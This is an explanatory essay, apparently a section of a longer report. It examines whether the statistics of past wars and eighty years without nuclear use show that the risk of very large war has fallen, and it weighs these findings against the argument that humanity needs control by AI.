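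To test the idea, the researchers simulated civil wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly ratios from the data. The simulated wars closely matched the range of sizes of real ones. Simulations in which deaths stayed constant from year to year produced too few civil wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. The match is impressive because the model has no parameters that could be adjusted to improve it. However, the researchers took the model's inputs from the same wars whose sizes they were trying to reproduce, so the model did not predict new data.

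Once annual deaths in a civil war pass about 500, they are more likely to fall than rise the next year. Rebels may run out of recruits or money, and a civil war usually draws on the population of only one country. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states. Governments can tax and conscript their people, and allies can join in, as they did in 1914. A large war between states therefore seems as likely to grow as to shrink.

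There is much less evidence on wars between states, with only 97 ratios from 18 conflicts. The researchers simulated these wars by borrowing escalation ratios from civil wars and multiplying the first-year tolls by 20, a factor they chose by hand. That version produced somewhat too few of the very largest wars. They got a better match by applying two ratios per year instead of one, reasoning that wars between states escalate faster. But several other versions fitted about as well, including one with three ratios per year. The simulations therefore show that escalation could produce Richardson's law, but they don't establish that it did so in this particular way.

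Other explanations remain possible. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) starts from single attacks and battles, whose sizes also roughly follow a power law, with a density exponent of around 2.5. Adding up simulated events like these produces whole wars with exponents close to the real ones, between about 1.5 and 1.7. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) tracks the exponent for single events over 180-day periods and treats a sharp drop as a warning that fighters may be joining forces for larger attacks.

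*Random Reward Phase-Type Distributions with Applications in Latent Severity Modeling* (2026) seems to contradict the escalation model. In its analysis of conflicts before 1900, casualties start high, and then the war either ends quickly or becomes less deadly. But this pattern is inferred from each war's total casualties and length, without yearly figures, and the data exclude both world wars. The pattern may hold for most wars but not for the rare ones that grow, which matter most for the tail.

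If wars become enormous by escalating, stopping a few from growing would be enough to prevent catastrophe, even if other wars still broke out. Neyman's night watchman could do that by force, while mediators and allied governments already try to do it by other means. But nobody can tell early on which wars will grow. When Clauset and colleagues simulated a future civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most of the results fell between 1,000 and a million battle deaths. An enforcer would have to intervene in many wars that would have stayed small, or wait and risk acting too late.

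## Has the risk of a very large war fallen since 1945?

Large wars between states began about half as often between 1940 and 2003 as between 1823 and 1939, and the major powers have not fought a direct, large-scale war with one another since 1945. It is much harder to tell whether the risk of a very large war has fallen. Statisticians who study the same wars disagree about whether the relative peace since 1945 reflects a real change or luck.

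### The long peace and its possible causes

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" in 1986. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone forty years without all-out war, despite provocations that might well have caused one in earlier times. He did not mean that the world had become peaceful. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes his description of the period, which includes enormous stockpiles of weapons and "protracted and devastating limited wars".

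Even this limited claim needs some care, because American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Anyone who dates the long peace from 1945 has to hold that China was not yet a major power.

Pinker adopted the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and added a "New Peace" after the Cold War. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) had already found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The wars since 2020 have reversed part of the second fall.

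People who think the long peace is more than luck usually credit a mix of nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and norms against conquest. Nuclear weapons make a war between their owners close to suicidal. Trade can make it more profitable to do business with a neighbour than to conquer it. Established democracies have rarely fought one another, and there are many more of them than in 1945. The UN Charter forbids states from seizing territory by force, and few have annexed much of a neighbour's territory since.

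The political scientist John Mueller emphasises a change in attitudes. Before the First World War, serious writers in Europe and North America routinely called war holy, cleansing and progressive, and called peace debasing, but hardly anyone did after 1918. The deadliest war on record still began only 21 years later, so the change in attitudes was not enough by itself to prevent another very large war.

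Nuclear deterrence can't fully explain the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, points out that the three longest periods without such a war all came after 1815, and that two of them ended before nuclear weapons existed. He concludes that the decline began in 1815, not 1945. A long peace can still end in a very large war, though. The one that began in 1871 lasted 43 years and ended with the First World War.

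### Clauset's test

Clauset asked how often such a quiet period would occur if nothing had changed. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, kept the year in which each began, and gave each a new size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes. He repeated this many times to produce alternative histories in which the risk is stationary, meaning the underlying probabilities never change.

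Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. In the real record, 19 large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Yet about 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contained a cluster like the ten large wars that began between 1914 and 1939.

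The 62 per cent figure is the chance that so quiet a period occurs somewhere in the 181 years, not specifically after 1940. Allowing for every possible starting date makes sense if people noticed the long peace first and looked for explanations afterwards. But nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived in 1945, which gave independent reasons to expect a change around then. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10 per cent. That is still above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for rejecting "no change", but it makes luck a less plausible explanation.

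Clauset also calculated how long the quiet would have to continue to become statistically significant. If large wars kept beginning every 12.8 years, it would take until about 2103. Even if no large wars began after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

Clauset's counts are consistent with a dramatic change in the rate of large wars after the Second World War, although he infers that any change cannot have been dramatic. He counts 19 large wars in the earlier 117 years and five in the later 64. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the later rate runs from about one seventh of the earlier rate to about a third above it. The world total may also hide regional changes that cancel out. Clauset notes that European powers stopped fighting one another while conflicts in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia became more common.

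### Waiting times and Pinker's replies

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar verdict from their 2,000-year record. By their figures, wars that kill at least 10 million people have come 133 years apart on average. If they begin at random at a constant rate, the chance of waiting at least *t* years for the next one is e^(−*t*/133). For 80 years that is 0.55, so a gap as long as the one since 1945 is slightly more likely than not. (This leaves aside Mao's rule, which their list counts as a conflict.)

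The chance falls to 5 per cent only when the gap reaches about 400 years (133 × ln 20). If such wars had ended for good in 1945, this test would not confirm it until about 2343.

Pinker first answered Taleb in a 2012 essay, "Fooled by Belligerence". He objected that Taleb was attacking a forecast that *Better Angels* never made. The book describes a past fall in violence and accepts that it could reverse. This defends the book but limits what it can be used for, because a fall in past deaths offers little reassurance about the next war unless the risk has fallen too.

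Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) report in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* that Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat thought it a mistake to conclude that nothing had changed without comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War. This is a fair criticism of Cirillo and Taleb, who also haven't published their dataset, so other researchers can't make the comparison themselves. It applies less to Clauset, who did compare the two periods.

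### Studies that find a change

Several statisticians have looked for a change point, a date at which the statistical pattern of a series appears to shift. In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, Nils Lid Hjort examined the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. He compared the wars before and after each possible date and found the clearest difference at February 1965, when the Vietnam War was escalating. The probability that a war exceeds a given size was modelled as falling with a power of that size. The exponent was 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones, which implies that a war above the threshold was much less likely to become very large in the later period.

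That difference, if real, means a much lower risk of a very large war. The exponent and frequency of the earlier wars imply a chance of about 54 per cent per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, while those of the later wars imply about 3 per cent. But 14 wars are too few to estimate an exponent precisely. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5, which allows a risk per century from far below 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

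Hjort reports a 0.007 probability that a difference this large would occur by chance. But he first chose the date at which the difference was clearest, which makes a low probability much easier to get. His more general test for a change at any date was not significant, and a version tuned to find a single break gave a probability of 0.06. His colleague Céline Cunen says in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that the 1965 date is not "bomb-proof".

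*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and the most likely date of a change moved to 1950. Cunen's doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), explains that the method assumes exactly one sudden change, so it will produce a date even if nothing changed. The researchers therefore also estimated the size of the change, and found a significant fall after 1950 in the death toll that a quarter of wars exceeded. Cunen still describes the work as a way of generating hypotheses, and says that they should perhaps have tested first whether the series had changed at all.

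Fagan and colleagues did not fix the number of changes in advance. They ran two detection methods and were most confident in the dates that both found. This was sensible because both methods often found changes in artificial data that contained none. In one set of trials, the first method found at least three changes about 64 per cent of the time, and the second found at least one about 44 per cent of the time.

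With civil and colonial wars included, the procedure detected changes in the Correlates of War data in 1913 and 1946. In other versions of the data, it also detected possible changes in the 1830s or 1840s, the mid-1930s and 1994. It detected no change in wars between non-state groups.

The two main dates fall on either side of the world wars. They are good evidence that the years between them were exceptionally violent, but not that the years since have been exceptionally peaceful. The present may resemble the decades before 1913, which were followed by the First World War.

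In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) retested Clauset's hypothesis of no change, dividing deaths by world population and trying 1950 as well as 1945 as the boundary. They could reject the hypothesis for some definitions of a large war, but they found a downward shift only when they both used the 1950 boundary and divided by population. Dividing by population tends to produce a decline by itself.

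### Braumoeller's case against a decline

Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) makes the fullest case against the view that this risk has fallen. *An End to War*, Ohio State University's description of his earlier research, summarises his view that the apparent decline of war is a statistical anomaly. He distinguishes how often states start fighting from how deadly their wars become. States began fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to spread or to kill on an enormous scale once they started.

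He fitted one power law to the sizes of wars from 1816 to the end of the Second World War and another to those since, and could not reject the hypothesis that both had the same exponent. A critic quoted by The Dupuy Institute warns that if wars still escalate as they used to, a war deadlier than either world war is "not at all unlikely" in a reader's lifetime. That wording is reasonable if nothing has changed, because a 40 per cent risk per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War implies a risk of about 26 per cent over 60 years.

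Braumoeller attributes long periods of peace to international orders, which are sets of shared expectations about how states should behave. The Concert of Europe was one, and the Western alliance after 1945 was another. Orders reduce fighting among their members but can clash violently with rival orders. This would explain why peace can last for decades and then collapse without any change in human nature. It also implies that people can build peaceful arrangements, although they have not yet built one that includes everybody.

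His statistical argument is weaker than it looks. With so few wars, two periods could have quite different exponents without the difference being statistically significant. The exponent also doesn't measure how often wars begin. If wars became half as frequent but kept the same distribution of sizes, the exponent would not change, but the risk of a very large war would fall by about half.

### Why the same wars support different conclusions

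Much of the disagreement is about whether to study all wars or only the largest. Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. They compared the number of wars that began after 1950 with the number that would have begun if the rate from 1800 to 1950 had continued. The table applies their calculation to wars of three sizes.

| Soldiers killed in the war | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Wars recorded, 1951–2011 |
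|---|---|---|
| Any number that qualifies for the list | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

The fall in wars of all sizes is far too large to be due to chance, and the fall among wars above the median is probably real. But wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers began exactly as often as expected. One began about every 15 years after 1950, compared with every 7 years from 1900 to 1950 and every 33 years in the nineteenth century. The table gives some reason to worry less about conventional war in general, but very little reason to worry less about another world war.

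Spagat and colleagues reply that the data contain too few large wars for a test to detect a real fall. Even for wars above the median size, their method has less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent drop. They are right, but the same lack of data also makes a rise hard to detect. Four wars of more than 100,000 deaths would be unsurprising if the rate had halved since 1950, and only mildly surprising if it had doubled.

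The choice of dataset matters most for the nineteenth century. For the years before 1914, the list of wars Clauset uses includes only those between states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884. These gaps make any later decline harder to see. The list also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. Project Mars includes them, which makes it better for measuring war in general but less clearly better for estimating the risk of a war between great powers.

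Moving the boundary from 1945 to 1950 changes which period includes the Korean War, because researchers usually assign a war to the year in which it began. Korea's 544,000 to 718,000 battle deaths therefore count toward the peaceful period if that period starts in 1946, but toward the violent one before it if it starts in 1951.

Spagat and colleagues defend 1950 as the turning point with history as well as statistics. Before the Korean War, American planners had hardly considered fighting a limited war. During the war, each side tried to conquer the other half of the peninsula and failed at terrible cost. Afterwards the superpowers mostly competed at the edges of each other's spheres of influence. This explanation is plausible, but a historian could also make a case for 1945 or for the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Choosing whichever plausible date best fits the data makes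 it more likely that a chance pattern will be mistaken for a trend.

The estimated probability of a decline also depends on the baseline. Spagat and colleagues also used Bayesian methods, which combine earlier expectations with new data. For wars of all sizes, they put the probability that the rate fell after 1950 at 91 per cent with expectations based on 1800 to 1950, but at 79 per cent with expectations based only on 1900 to 1950. For wars that killed more than about 30,000 soldiers, the evidence was ambiguous and on some measures leaned against a decline.

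### The wars since 2022

None of these tests includes the full-scale war in Ukraine, because Clauset's data end in 2003 and Project Mars ends in 2011. As a rough check, about two large wars between states would have begun from 2004 to 2026 at the pace of 1940 to 2003, and nearly four at the pace before 1940.

The war in Ukraine has certainly killed at least 26,625 people in battle, and the war with Iran that began in 2026 would be a second such war if it killed that many. Two such wars would match the pace of the long peace, but they would also be quite compatible with the older pace. The recent rise in deaths from all organised violence is a separate matter, because much of it came from civil wars and massacres that Clauset's list leaves out.

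Spagat and colleagues found that the fall after 1950 was not statistically significant for the largest quarter of wars in their data. They calculated that it would become significant if fewer than four wars of that size began between 2012 and 2031. By March 2023 they thought the war in Ukraine was almost certainly one. The wars in Ethiopia and Sudan could be two more, depending on how researchers classify them. If both count, one more war of that size by 2031 would keep the fall from becoming significant.

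### What weak evidence allows each side to say

Clauset finds it sobering that the risk of a large war seems to have stayed constant despite great efforts to lower it. A supporter of control by AI could argue from this result that if treaties, trade and the United Nations have made no difference in eighty years, perhaps no human remedy would be enough.

But the test could not show whether these efforts made a difference, and the same counts would fit a fall of more than four fifths. Clauset tested the hypothesis of "no change", so the burden of proof fell on the claim that the long peace reflects a real change. If he had instead tested the hypothesis that the rate of large wars halved in 1940, the data would not have rejected that either.

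We can also use Cirillo and Taleb's waiting times to judge how much eighty years without a war with 10 million deaths should change our view of the risk of one. The table gives the chance of such a gap if that risk had changed in 1945.

| Risk since 1945, compared with before | Average wait between wars | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | 33 years | 9% |
| Twice as high | 67 years | 30% |
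| Unchanged | 133 years | 55% |
| Half as high | 266 years | 74% |
| One tenth as high | 1,330 years | 94% |

Someone in 1945 might have thought the risk equally likely to stay the same or fall to a tenth. After eighty years without a very large war, that person should put the chance of the fall at about 63 per cent, a modest rise from 50. Those years are stronger evidence against a large increase. Someone who had thought the risk equally likely to stay the same or quadruple should now put the chance of the increase at about 14 per cent.

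So the record contains too little data to prove either that peace will last or that human self-government is failing. These statistics support Huer's certainty about a nuclear holocaust no more than they would support a promise of permanent peace. Anyone who dismisses the long peace because it has not reached the 5 per cent standard can't then treat a few bad years since 2020 as proof that people are becoming more dangerous.

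A case for control by AI can rest on the risk already being too high, even if it is not rising. But almost all the wars on these lists were fought without nuclear weapons, so they are a limited guide to the current risk.

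## What do eighty years without nuclear war show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Those 81 years make an annual risk above about 4 per cent hard to believe, but they are little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. To narrow the range, researchers study close calls, model how a war could start by mistake and ask experts for forecasts, but all three methods depend heavily on judgement.

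### What the record rules out

If each year carries the same independent risk, *p*, of a nuclear attack, the chance of 81 years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^81.

| Annual risk of a nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the annual risk that would make 81 years without nuclear war only 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6 per cent a year, and the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of years gives 3.7.

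A best estimate of the annual risk has to be above zero, even though the record shows no attacks in 81 years, because a risk of zero would mean that nuclear war is impossible. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without, which gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The rule assumes at the outset that every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, which is a strange starting point for nuclear war because it gives even odds that the risk exceeds 50 per cent a year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 100 per cent. It adds half a year of each kind, which lowers the estimate to 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent.

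Laplace's rule implies a 50 per cent chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 81 years, and the Jeffreys prior implies 29 per cent. No fact about nuclear weapons determines which method to use.

If the annual risk of a nuclear attack were 0.1 per cent, the chance of a record like this one would be 92 per cent. If the risk were 1 per cent, the chance would be 44 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, which is as strong as the evidence from a single toss landing heads that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. Over a century, the lower risk adds up to a 10 per cent chance of an attack and the higher one to 63 per cent.

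The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from the beginning of 1945 would add a year in which a nuclear attack happened, and Laplace's rule would give 2.4 per cent, twice as much. Leaving that year out is reasonable, because only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But the same reasoning would exclude the years before the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has spent years estimating the risk, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955. That leaves 71 years without an attack and raises Laplace's estimate slightly, to 1.4 per cent.

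### Years that were not alike

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that every year carries the same risk. Hellman assumes a constant risk in his model, but he concedes that the real risk has varied a great deal.

Suppose 80 of the years each had a risk of 0.1 per cent and one year, 1962, had a risk of one in three. The chance of getting through all 81 would be 62 per cent. The average annual risk would be about 0.5 per cent, which is five times too high for a calm year and more than sixty times too low for a year like 1962. A forecast for next year would depend mostly on whether a crisis was coming, and that cannot be learned from the average.

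The weapons and the countries that own them have also changed. One state had nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine have them now. The world's arsenals grew to roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and have since shrunk by more than four fifths. The United States and Russia limited their arsenals by treaty for most of the past half century, and now have no such limits. Some of these changes probably lowered the risk of an attack and others raised it, so an average over the whole period could overstate or understate today's risk.

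### Three close calls

The most dangerous crisis on record began in October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, while some advisers urged air strikes and an invasion. On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

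According to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been one in three. His guess may have been too low, because the Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

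The third case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

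### Luck or working safeguards?

People who credit luck emphasise how much depended on chance and on the character of a few individuals. A different duty officer might have reported the 1983 warning as genuine, and a different officer on the submarine might have agreed with the captain. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war and still nearly lost control of their own forces.

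People who credit safeguards point out that each incident was several steps away from war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate. Russia had little reason to expect an American attack when the Norwegian rocket went up, and its radar tracked the rocket well enough to correct the first impression.

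Both sides can find support in the fact that none of these incidents led to war. If ten incidents since 1945 had each carried a one-in-three chance of a nuclear attack, the chance of no attack would have been under 2 per cent. At one in twenty each, it would have been 60 per cent. The absence of war after so many incidents is therefore evidence that most of them carried a low risk. But such incidents keep happening, so even a small risk from each adds up.

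How much the safeguards can be trusted depends on whether they fail independently. If three people each have a one-in-ten chance of believing a false alarm, and each judges it independently, the chance that all three believe it is one in a thousand. But in a crisis, the same fear and bad information could affect all three, and the chance might be closer to one in ten. This makes Cuba and 1983 more worrying than 1995, because in both cases leaders already had grounds to expect an attack.

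### How models turn close calls into rates

In 2008, Hellman estimated the yearly risk of all-out nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying four numbers. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three led to a major crisis. He assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance each that a major crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon and that this use would lead to all-out war. The product is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

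The 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two numbers, for which there are no data, because no crisis has yet led to nuclear use. Vice reports that Hellman also put a person's chance of being killed by a nuclear weapon at 10 per cent, or about 0.13 per cent a year over an 80-year life.

Hellman's calculation is a simple version of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how small failures can combine into a disaster. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a much more detailed fault tree for wars between the United States and Russia that begin with a false alarm. It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they happen at random but at a steady average rate.

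According to a summary by IEET, a technology think tank, the model starts with possible triggers, such as research rockets, faulty computer chips and nuclear terrorism. The country that detects one follows procedures to decide whether the attack is real and whether to retaliate. The model has separate inputs for times of low and high tension, since leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis.

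A simplified version with invented numbers shows how sensitive such models are to their assumptions. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, the two countries are in crisis 5 per cent of the time, and leaders have a 5 per cent chance of launching if an alarm comes during a crisis. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.025 per cent. Raising the chance of launching to 50 per cent makes the annual risk ten times as high, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

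Even the frequency of false alarms is poorly documented. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) notes that little public data exists on the emergency conferences American officers hold to assess possible attacks, and the figures it discusses cover only 1977 to 1983.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the chance of an accidental nuclear war is about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. They assume that the warning and launch systems have worked in roughly the same way since about 1975. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding an accidental war for the 51 years since then would be only 2.5 per cent, so the top of the range is doubtful. At 0.9 per cent a year, it would be 63 per cent.

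Some of the same researchers later tried to cover every route to nuclear war, including deliberate attacks, in *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018). They set out the scenarios but gave no overall probability, because they thought this would take more analysis than one paper could provide. Governments may be no better able to estimate it. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

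These models are more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk than for estimating its size. A reform that halves the number of serious false alarms halves the risk of war from that cause, whatever the other estimates are.

### What forecasters and experts expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists. The respondents were 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They estimated the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public.

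A quarter of the experts put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. Those who gave high figures cited tension between nuclear powers, new military technology and weaker arms control. Those who gave low figures argued that deterrence has worked since 1945, that most leaders are rational, and that killing 10 million people would take a large attack on major cities.

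Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The table converts all the results into annual risks, though the surveys asked about very different events.

| Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
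| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Over 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The experts of 2005 gave the attack a one-in-five chance, and it did not happen. That is only weak evidence against their forecast, which implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

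Eighty-one years without such a catastrophe cannot settle the disagreement between the two groups surveyed in 2024, because both of their estimates make that record likely. Its chance would be 82 per cent with an annual risk of 0.24 per cent, and 96 per cent with a risk of 0.05 per cent. Superforecasters have done better than specialists on many political questions, which is a reason to lean towards their lower figure. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within six months, and that skill may not carry over to an event decades away that has never happened.

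The survey also suggests that measures short of control by AI could reduce the risk. The median expert thought that six conventional measures together would halve the chance of a catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster expected a fall of 42 per cent. The two most popular measures were to set up a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and to have each state review how its weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. However, the median expert gave each of these only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted within about three years. A supporter of control by AI could reasonably answer that the measures won't reduce the risk if governments don't adopt them.

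### What has changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of these forecasts predate several events that might have changed them. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought with aircraft, missiles and drones. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale fighting of this kind between nuclear-armed states. The experts surveyed in 2024 had estimated a 20 per cent chance that, by 2030, a conflict between the two countries would kill more than 500 people in a year. They said such a conflict would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 40 per cent, while the median superforecaster said it would make no difference. The 2025 fighting stopped after four days and killed fewer than 500 people. It showed that nuclear weapons do not always prevent fighting between states that have them, and that such fighting can end without nuclear use.

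The 2026 war with Iran poses a different danger, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. An attack might delay an Iranian bomb or convince Iran's leaders that they need one. In 2024, the median expert thought the risk of catastrophe would be 50% higher if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, and the median superforecaster thought it would be 20% higher.

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The loss of information may matter as much as the loss of the treaty's limits. Haggag argues that without its inspections and data exchanges, military planners will know less about the other side and tend to assume the worst. Britain and France have also said they will disclose less about their arsenals. Haggag adds that long-range drones and accurate conventional missiles can now threaten nuclear forces, as Ukraine's attack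 on Russia's strategic bombers showed. A country could therefore feel pressure to escalate even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon against it.

The way states are handling nuclear warheads is more worrying than the total number. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate of 12,187 warheads worldwide, slightly fewer than a year earlier. But states are moving weapons from storage onto missiles and aircraft, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising. China's arsenal grew from 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Three key nuclear developments in 2026*.

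*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in November and December 2025. Seventy-eight per cent expected that no nuclear weapons would be used in the next ten years, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. But 85 per cent expected at least one more country or territory to acquire them, and more than 40 per cent expected another world war.

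The survey counted how many people expected nuclear use, not how likely they thought it was. If everyone had put the chance at 30 per cent, all would have answered no. The survey also predates the war with Iran and the end of New START. Still, such a large swing in a year suggests that answers depend a good deal on the news, especially on whether Russia seems likely to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The events of 2025 and 2026 give good reason to think the risk has risen since the early 2020s, but nobody can reliably measure by how much.

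### Would anyone be left to record a catastrophe?

A more basic objection to relying on the record of no nuclear war since 1945 is that people can only observe a past in which humanity survived. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to count the years. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record misleading about disasters that destroy all observers, and calls the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow.

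Two groups of a thousand worlds illustrate the argument. The annual extinction risk is 0.1 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. After 81 years, about 922 worlds in the first group and 443 in the second would still have people in them. Survivors in both groups would see the same record, one without an extinction, so according to the argument they could not use it to work out which group their world belongs to.

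The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024). He argues that the missing histories do not bias estimates the way studying only survivors usually does, because humanity's survival is evidence that extinction events are rare, and this offsets the effect of the missing histories. In the example, 922 of the 1,365 surviving worlds, or 68 per cent, have the lower risk, so people who do not know which kind of world they live in should favour the lower risk by two to one, as in the ordinary calculation.

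The dispute is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Thomas's position seems more convincing because humanity has only one history, and a high risk of extinction would have made it less likely that anyone would be here in 2026. A defender of the anthropic shadow can compare our existence to finding ourselves on a habitable planet, which does not show that most planets are habitable. But there are so many planets that we would expect someone to live on a habitable one even if such planets were rare. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

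Whether we correct for the anthropic shadow makes little difference for most nuclear wars, because many people would survive them. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive, and even one that killed five billion would leave about three billion survivors. If we weight each possible history by how many people it leaves alive, eighty years without a war of that larger size still favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by about 1.4 to one, compared with two to one without the weighting. Close calls also leave plenty of witnesses. The anthropic shadow could therefore seriously distort estimates of extinction risk, but not estimates of the risk of nuclear use or of the wars most likely to follow it.

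### From one bomb to an unrecoverable catastrophe

The 81 years without a nuclear attack are evidence about the chance of nuclear attacks of any size, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A state could use a single weapon against a military base and then stop. To cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, a war would have to spread, destroy many cities and have effects severe enough to prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

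Hunger might kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and harvests would fail around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. In an editorial arguing for disarmament, *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, Abbasi (2025) warns that smoke from cities set alight by 2 per cent of the world's arsenal could starve more than two billion people. The warning reflects published research. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and other scientists estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

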